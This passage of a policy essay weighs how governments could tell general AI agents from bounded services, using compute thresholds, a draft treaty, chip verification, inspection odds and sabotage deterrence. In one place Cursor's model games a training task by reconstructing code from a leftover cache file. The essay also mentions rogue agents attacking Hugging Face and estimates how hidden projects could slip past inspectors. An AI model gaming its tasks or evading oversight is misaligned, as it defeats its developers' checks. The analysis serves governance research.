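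Critics can reply that none of this will hold because autonomy is a matter of degree. The European Commission's guidelines describe a range from manual operation to systems that work without any human involvement. Each of the shop owner's changes was small and useful. Any line between them would separate two nearly identical systems, and companies would push for the next small step. *Mind the Gap* argues that autonomy is not only a matter of degree, because going from a single answer to a repeating loop with tools changes a system's structure. That is true, but many useful services already have such loops, so a line drawn there would be too strict for Drexler's purposes.

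Lawmakers often draw a line where risk changes gradually, as with speed limits and the age of adulthood. These lines work because officials can measure speed and age, and because both are roughly related to the risk. An AI system's expiry date, spending limit and list of accounts are also measurable, and much easier to check than its autonomy.

But speed limits also work because roads can tolerate a lot of speeding. A line that most companies obey may not be enough in a world without strong defenses, which can't tolerate many rogue agents. Someone with a downloaded model can turn it into an agent in an afternoon, with a script no longer than the shop owner's. To stop someone who ignores the definition, governments would have to withhold something the agent needs, such as model weights, access to accounts or computing power.

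## Can limits on training compute tell agents from services?

Computing power is the only ingredient of an agent that governments already know how to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform to train a model. An Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators like to use training compute. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data before training begins, so officials can act before the model exists. A cloud company can confirm it without seeing the developer's code. A developer could evade a limit on test scores by making a model do badly on the test, but cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model. Large training runs also need chips that few companies can make. According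 to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines.

### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model is still legal, but its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that these rules would become enforceable in August and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. It can change the number without new legislation,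 and France and Germany want it raised to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025).

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed the European threshold and 81 will have passed the American one.

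Regulators use these thresholds to decide whom to question. A cap would go further and forbid training above a certain number of operations, as several draft treaties propose.

### Two teams and one base model

Suppose two teams download Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The usual rule, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also applies, is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter used, and generating text takes two.

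The first team makes a translation service by training the model on 10 billion tokens of translated documents. At six operations per parameter for each token, training the model's 32 billion parameters takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. The second team wants a general agent. It has the model attempt a million long tasks of about 100,000 tokens each, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever worked. Generating each token and learning from it takes eight operations per parameter, for a total of about 2.6 × 10²². The team then adds a scaffold and a one-sentence standing goal, neither of which requires training.

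The table adds three larger budgets for comparison. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| What the team builds | Base model | Further training | Scaffold | Total | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation service | 5.8 | 0.002 | 0 | 5.80 | No |
| General agent, modest post-training | 5.8 | 0.026 | 0 | 5.83 | No |
| General agent, a large reasoning budget for early 2025 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.8 | No |
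| General agent, as much reinforcement learning as pre-training | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 11.6 | Yes |
| Coding service with Composer 2's proportions | 5.8 | 17.4 | 0 | 23.2 | Yes |

The totals in the first two rows differ by 0.4%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate for the base model. The agent's post-training would also be cheap. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Nvidia used about 140,000 hours on H100 chips to perform some 10²³ operations when it trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra to reason. At that rate, and at $2 an hour, the second team would pay about $72,000. If the team decided the downloaded model was already good enough and wrote only the scaffold, it would use fewer training operations than the translators.

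Some real developers have spent even smaller shares. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, less than 0.2%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes training a tool-using agent with reinforcement learning in about 55 hours on one GPU. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents did the post-training. One used 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above two others whose trainers had each used about 1,000.

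Frontier laboratories now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they did for the first reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training those early models. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the models grew.

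A developer that spends this much can cross a threshold through post-training alone. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on K2.5, and one of its vice presidents said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). If Epoch's figure for K2.5 is right, Composer 2 is well above the European threshold. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, at 85%.

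But Composer 2 is a service in Drexler's sense, because it takes a programming task, changes some files and stops. The compute total measures how much training a model received. It would be the same if the training had been for open-ended work, because chips perform the same multiplications and additions whether a model is learning to translate contracts or to run a company.

Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because post-training then usually took about 1% as much compute and downstream developers repeat it constantly. Under that method, the translation service and all three agents in the table would have the same compute total. The AI Act's explanatory text also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which makes more sense now that post-training can be so large. Regulators would still have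 to decide whether to count failed attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days, including several runs of each stage to find good settings.

### Ability that doesn't show up in the total

A developer can also improve results by letting a trained model think for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in the computing used to answer improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computing to answer. Ord points out that existing thresholds classify the model itself, whereas a threshold that counted this extra computing would depend on how people used the model.

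Many methods of extra thinking stop helping beyond a certain point, and the user pays for the thinking every time. If each copy does a hundred times as much thinking, the same chips can run only one-hundredth as many copies. An agent that depended on this would therefore be expensive to run and slow to multiply, which would help the defenders. One commenter on Ord's later essay argued that training still matters because it raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping.

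Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, lets the small model's developer use much less compute. DeepSeek-V3 gained some of its reasoning ability this way. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student model might stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations while being nearly as capable as its teacher. It adds that the Act also lets officials use benchmarks and other technical tools to classify models by their capabilities, even when they fall below that threshold.

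Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. K2.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 was in 2023, but its training compute is below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeded.

### A first filter, or a ban?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over another number. She gives examples of small models beating much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which easily outperformed BLOOM despite having 4.5% as many parameters. She would replace the fixed threshold with one adjusted each year to cover a certain percentage of new models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance.

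Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually mean greater ability, and greater ability usually means more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. Officials use compute, which is easy to measure, to pick out a few models, then test those models carefully before deciding what their developers must do. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms have to assess their risks.

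This is a good answer to Hooker for the largest models. If the filter picks out a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on tests. But the filter is much less useful for finding agents, because both the translation service and the modest agent in the table would fall below the threshold, and neither would reach the second stage unless something else drew attention to it. A cap has no second stage. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore gives little support for banning agents by limiting compute.

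Hooker's moving threshold would keep the officials' workload steady, but it could end scrutiny of a model simply because newer models were larger. If a certain level of ability is enough for an agent to do irreversible harm, the older model is no safer than before.

### What a cap costs the defense

A cap on training compute can still limit what every system can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building limits into chips so that oversized training runs become impossible or prohibitively difficult. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such limits work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and every model small enough to stay below the limit is harmless. While both conditions hold, nobody can build a dangerous agent, even deliberately, so courts don't have to decide what counts as an agent.

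A cap on training compute could make the world less safe, because it would also stop everyone from building the most capable services, which Drexler's defense depends on. In the earlier example, 500 actors each had a 1% chance per year of releasing a rogue agent, and a defense that stopped 99% of the agents left a 39% risk over ten years. Suppose a cap makes half of those agents too weak to do irreversible harm, but the defenders' weaker services now stop only 97% of the rest. The risk would rise to 53%, though all these numbers are invented.

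A cap on training compute is more attractive before the defense exists, when there is little containment to lose. Even then, a cap that halves the yearly danger but doubles the time needed to prepare leaves the total danger during preparation unchanged.

The defenders would also lose much of their lead, because the best-funded developers would have to stop at the cap while others caught up. Better methods would still let everyone build more capable systems under the cap. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs make up a small share of that spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, so a limit on individual training runs would not restrict much of the research on better methods.

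A cap on training compute would hurt bounded services less than general agents if specialized models perform better than general ones for the same training compute. In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor says that concentrating entirely on coding let it match leading models at a lower cost to users. But Composer 2 itself began as a general model, and any advantage from specialization may not last. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi gave specialist models intensive reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one general model.

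Governments could exempt defensive services from the cap. They would then have to judge what each large training run was for, which they couldn't do by counting operations.

### Signals closer to purpose

Officials could ask developers to report their *training environments*, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. A useful report would cover how long the tasks last, which tools the model may use, what earns a reward and whether each task has an end. With such a report, an inspector could easily tell our two teams apart and might also spot worrying behavior early. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model instead found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the missing code from it. Cursor caught this and similar tricks with monitoring tools.

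The report would help less in telling a long-running coding service from an agent. Cursor trains its models to work on long tasks and to summarize their own work so they can continue, and an agent needs both skills. An agent's standing goal may appear only after training, when a customer types it in. Reporting is still worth requiring from large developers, who have the records and a reputation to lose, but a small team with a downloaded model would probably report nothing.

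Licensing post-training would, in principle, cover smaller projects. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison caps post-training at 10²³ operations. The second team used about a quarter of that, so officials would need a much lower limit to catch it. But a limit of 2 × 10²¹ operations would require licences for many ordinary translation projects and still miss someone who trained a small agent on one GPU over a weekend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Licensing is more practical when a company keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning to customers, because the company can refuse anyone without a licence.

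Limits on *running many copies* of a model apply after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds can't regulate AI by themselves and that governments also need ways to monitor, verify and restrict models in use. A limit on copies wouldn't tell agents from services, because a single copy can be an agent and a popular translation service needs thousands. An agent based on K2.5 that wrote 50 tokens a second for a year would perform only about 10²⁰ operations, as many as an A100 could perform in four days, not counting those needed to reread its notes.

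These limits can slow agents down after an accident like the one at OpenAI. If a cloud company had to get a named person's approval before an account went from ten long-running copies to a thousand, a rogue agent would have more trouble multiplying there, and the security services would have more time to find it. But the security services would also need permission to run large numbers of copies, and the limit would not affect an agent running on privately owned chips.

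## How would violations be found and stopped?

Governments can't enforce a limit on computing against an agent on privately owned chips unless they know where the chips are and what they are running. They would also need a response ready for any violation they found. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest plan for this. It is a draft treaty by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a commentary on each article.

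The draft targets artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would stop dangerous general agents indirectly, by preventing anyone from training stronger general models, but it has no separate ban on general agents.

### Limits on chips and ideas

Under the draft, training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may use only approved techniques, and anyone planning one must first show the code and data to inspectors and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many are public, so a separate rule caps further training of existing models at 10²³. The team in the earlier example that used 2.6 × 10²² operations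 to turn Kimi K2.5 into an agent would be under this cap but would still need permission.

The caps depend on controlling the chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where the owners could keep using them. Governments would list the chips, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. If they couldn't tell what a declared cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

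Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At the efficiency the draft assumes, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, and 16 is already well within the range that Scher and colleagues expect to be quite difficult to detect, which is anything below 100 chips. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000.

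The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models under the same cap. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose systems, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would decide which of this work to ban and which to supervise, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

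Research on narrow AI, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Officials could approve even very large training runs for uses such as self-driving cars, and companies could keep running existing general models. Many of the AI services Drexler describes would survive, but his defense would be limited to roughly the general models that already exist.

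The treaty would leave a large gap for agents. A person who downloads an existing model and puts it in a scaffold hasn't trained anything, so no cap applies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published weights. They concede that if a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. In August 2025, they thought existing models didn't seem obviously able to do much to advance superintelligence. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research has since made that judgment much harder to rely on.

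### What inspectors can see

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips are being used as their owners claim and that nobody has undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, while several data centers in different places may be able to work together as one.

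Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none were missing. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, would also have them check that nobody was carrying model weights out on a thumb drive. (The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites.) A chip's response times to servers around the world might eventually show where it is, but the secret key that identifies the chip would need better protection.

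A chip registry shows where the chips are. To learn what they have been doing, inspectors could use *compute accounting*. The owner keeps a log of every job, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust. The owner then shows that the chip-hours not accounted for in the log are too few for a forbidden training run.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours to use in 90 days. If inspectors can explain 98% of them, 432,000 hours remain. At the MIRI draft's assumed efficiency, that is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5 times the draft's absolute limit. The post-training for the agent based on Kimi K2.5 would take at most about 36,000 hours, or 0.17% of the total, so inspectors would not notice it among the unexplained hours.

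*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research has been done. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

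The table compares the main methods, including what each would reveal about agents.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Would it reveal agent-building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and on-site counts | Where declared chips are | Usable now, given access | No |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared jobs explain the chips' time | Needs development and computers both sides trust | Only if inspectors also study the code |
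| Security features in chips | What a chip has been running | Some in commercial use, but not yet secure enough against states | Possibly, after analysis of the code |
| Data taps and power sensors | Whether activity matches the declared job | Needs development, though some devices could be fitted to existing chips | Rarely |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | In use now, with uncertain results | Yes, if a source knows the purpose |
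| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know | Usable now | Yes, if insiders know and talk |

Scher and Thiergart also favor slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training moves far more data between chips than answering questions in text does, so slow connections could prevent a large training run without stopping ordinary use. But an agent that was already trained would still run well on those chips.

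The methods that need the least technology are the best at revealing a project's purpose. An engineer who works on a project can explain what it is for, which a power meter can't show. The MIRI draft protects people who report violations and offers asylum to them and their families. But whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are.

Large laboratories employ many people who might report a violation. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could win very large majorities in Congress. Such protection would help at OpenAI or Anthropic,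 but it would help much less with a secret team of five who all believe in what they are doing, and would do little about an accident that the staff hadn't noticed.

### Looking for the research

Building an agent from an existing model may take so few chips that the best evidence is the research itself: the code, the experiments and the people who worked on them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check for forbidden AI research or make it less likely, but leaves open which research to forbid.

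Small experiments are very hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier has to test its ideas on more chips, which makes the team easier to detect.

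Skilled researchers are also scarce. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, so a government could keep track of a good share of them. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime. He informally guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

At declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Full-time auditors could also work on site, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher particularly recommends checking training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A hidden team might develop a new method on a few chips and then want a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors found the method there, they would know that somebody had done the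 research elsewhere.

These measures are designed to catch research that makes models more capable, so they could miss an agent built with well-known methods. The same code reviewer could check training environments for signs of open-ended work, instead of relying on developers to report them. This seems to me the most promising way to find agent-building inside a declared laboratory, though a person would have to sort out false alarms caused by long-running coding services. An undeclared project would have no such reviewer, so finding it would depend on intelligence gathering or a leak.

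Automating AI research will make secret projects harder to find. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, and any of those people might report it. Once AI can do the research, Scher points out, the project needs only chips. Methods governments could use today would then lose much of their value, because few insiders would be left to interview. Monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer objections than monitoring human researchers, but inspectors can do it only on chips they know about. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem.

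Some of his mechanisms would also be unpleasant to live with, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. He warns that a government could use such powers for political repression. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* discusses giving one international body a monopoly instead, which would require less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which arrangement is most feasible.

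### How long could a hidden project survive?

If each inspection cycle has a chance d of finding a hidden project, and the cycles are independent, the project survives k cycles with probability

(1 − d)^k

The MIRI draft has governments update their chip lists every 90 days, so a cycle can be a quarter of a year. It allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country, or five a quarter. Suppose intelligence agencies have narrowed the search to 100 sites, one of which contains the project, and inspectors always recognize it when they get there. Five visits then give d = 5%. With 25 suspected sites d is 20%, and with ten it is 50%.

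| Chance of discovery per quarter (d) | Survives one quarter | Survives one year | Survives two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

A project using 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If the intelligence was fairly good (d = 20%), inspectors would have an 83% chance of finding it in time. But the same chips could finish the post-training for the agent based on Kimi K2.5 in about three weeks at the draft's assumed efficiency, or about three months at the slower rate Nvidia achieved with its reasoning model. Even inspectors with only ten sites to search would miss it half the time, and they might not visit at all before it was finished. Shorter inspection cycles wouldn't help by themselves, because the same 20 inspections a year would be spread over more cycles.

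Inspection is therefore much better at stopping people from training new models than from adapting old ones. Its success also depends on how many people try. If ten hidden teams each have a 17% chance of surviving for two years, the chance that at least one does is 84%.

The formula is too pessimistic if a project can't move and inspectors never visit the same site twice, because they will then get through 25 sites in five quarters. It is too optimistic if no agency thinks to look where the project is, since d is then zero in every cycle and waiting doesn't help. Inspectors also have to find the project early enough for somebody to act. Under the draft treaty, a government has five days to answer a complaint. The treaty's governing council may then order an inspection, and the government has another 24 hours to open the site.

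An inspection system can deter projects that it would have failed to find. A company will probably not start a project if it expects an 83% chance of being caught and prison for its managers if it is. The threat has less effect on a government that orders the project itself.

### Responding to a violation

Under the MIRI draft treaty, enforcement would begin with questions and inspections. If the treaty's governing council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing the facility. The states taking such action would have to keep it proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

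Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty, and could stop those countries from renting chips abroad. As a last resort, those countries could also be attacked, even though they had never agreed to this. In return for joining, a country would get supervised access to chips. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence.

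Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They expect the two countries together to be able to bring in or suppress almost everyone else, which is plausible while so few companies make advanced chips.

The two leading members are harder to restrain. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can order a challenge inspection only if both agree. Either could block an inspection of its own territory or a council call for sanctions against itself. To compensate, the draft lets each run its own intelligence operation and see everything the inspectors collect. A state can also take Protective Actions without the council's approval, although the council reviews them afterwards. If the two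 countries disagreed about a suspicious site, they would have only diplomacy, their own sanctions and the threat of force.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. Under their scheme, Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would begin with covert cyberattacks and might eventually strike data centers. They would not have to trust each other's promises or wait for a council to vote.

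A treaty could make the threat more effective by concentrating chips in a few declared facilities. Scher and colleagues point out in the MIRI draft that this makes the chips easier to watch and disable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. The MIRI draft has no such rule, because Scher and colleagues think a data center can probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

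Critics usually attack the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, an AI project may become dangerous without any visible change. A rival would have to choose between waiting for proof, which may mean acting too late, and acting on suspicion, which may start a war over an ordinary data center. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is also hard to believe. Even a successful strike might only delay the project, since it wouldn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere or anything the engineers had learned.

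However, a delay of a few years could be enough to prepare a good part of Drexler's defense. The threat of attack may also persuade governments to accept inspections, because a country that lets inspectors in is less likely to be attacked by mistake.

Sabotage works best when there are only about five capable companies and all of them depend on enormous data centers. It is of little use against thousands of people with downloaded models, because no government will bomb a foreign city to stop one hobbyist from running a model there. Local police would have to handle these people, so every country needs police who are willing and able to look for them.

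The threat also works poorly when the violation is an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI needed another week to work out that the agents were probably its own. A rival government trying to stop them would have had to identify them faster than OpenAI did, from outside the company, and then decide whether the attack was deliberate.

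## Would military demand keep some states outside?

A government that wants general agents for its armed forces might refuse to sign a ban on them, or might sign one with an exemption that defeats the ban's purpose. How many governments would do this depends partly on what their armed forces want from AI, because bounded services can supply much of it.

### What armed forces want from autonomy

Militaries want machines that react faster than people. A ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile. A system that identifies the missile, fires and stops is a service in Drexler's sense, even if no person approves the shot. Militaries also want weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. A drone that loses contact has to find its target alone, but its commander can set the target, area and time limit beforehand, and its battery will soon run out. An underwater vehicle that patrols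 for months under broad orders is closer to an agent. Using thousands of cheap drones with few operators mostly requires services too, because each drone has a limited job, as does the software that divides up the targets.

Cyber operations give states a much stronger reason to want general agents. A program hidden in an enemy's network may have to stay there for months without contacting its owner, avoid the people hunting for it, and decide for itself what to steal or damage. The same abilities would make it hard to recall. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* presumes that both countries would value AI for their own cyber operations, though neither wants those capabilities to spread to malicious actors.

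Military command could also move towards agents. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow uses such as image recognition from general systems that plan, reason and coordinate in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. They think the general systems may change security more, and that the boundary between the two is blurring. A headquarters that asks an AI system for a plan for one battle is using a service. If it lets the system run a whole campaign and reassign ships, aircraft and hackers as the war changes, it has something very like a general agent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

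A ban on agents wouldn't remove every military reason to race. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. Navies might then be able to find nuclear-missile submarines, which survive by hiding. Bounded research services could do all of this research without agents.

### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The United States is expanding its use of autonomous military systems. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in these systems, but Congress hasn't passed them.

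The Pentagon has also fought over permitted uses with Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it keep the company's products out of military contracts.

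The courts disagreed about those designations. In August, a federal court in California rejected one of them, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling.

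According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed in the appeal that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and a commander has good reason to worry about that. But the services strategy depends on every provider refusing dangerous requests, and a very large customer treated the possibility of refusal as a security risk.

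Civil AI law mostly doesn't apply to armed forces. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A system that also has civilian users stays under the Act, but a separate military version can be exempt. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which American AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside audits. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, points out that the accord doesn't regulate autonomous weapons or rogue agents capable of sophisticated cyberattacks.

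### The vote in New York and the talks in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The negotiators who met in Geneva the next month needed consensus, so any of the 128 member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. On November 21, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It did not decide whether the accord would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to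 ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments and that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings.

These talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without direct human control. Most such weapons perform bounded tasks, so even a complete treaty might not mention general agents. The talks are still a bad sign, because several of the strongest military powers refused binding limits that were less ambitious than limits on general agents would be. But a general agent that escapes endangers its owner along with everyone else, so those powers have a selfish reason to restrict general agents that doesn't apply to drones. Countries that use AI heavily in war also don't always oppose rules. Ukraine uses AI-powered drones against Russia, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження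 автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", and VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so it rests on Bessent's account. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

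Bessent described the agreement in two very different ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version covers every military decision an AI makes. Under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", so an officer could approve an operation and leave a general agent to run it for months. A program hidden in an enemy's network might never count as a major operation. Neither version stops a government from building or keeping a general agent.

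The United States and China have made some related promises in writing. In 2024 the two countries agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Their presidents' September 2026 meeting produced plans for a dialogue and an incident channel, and China's official account of the meeting says that AI "must be kept under human control". These statements of intent are useful, but they come with no inspections.

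### When would restraint be stable?

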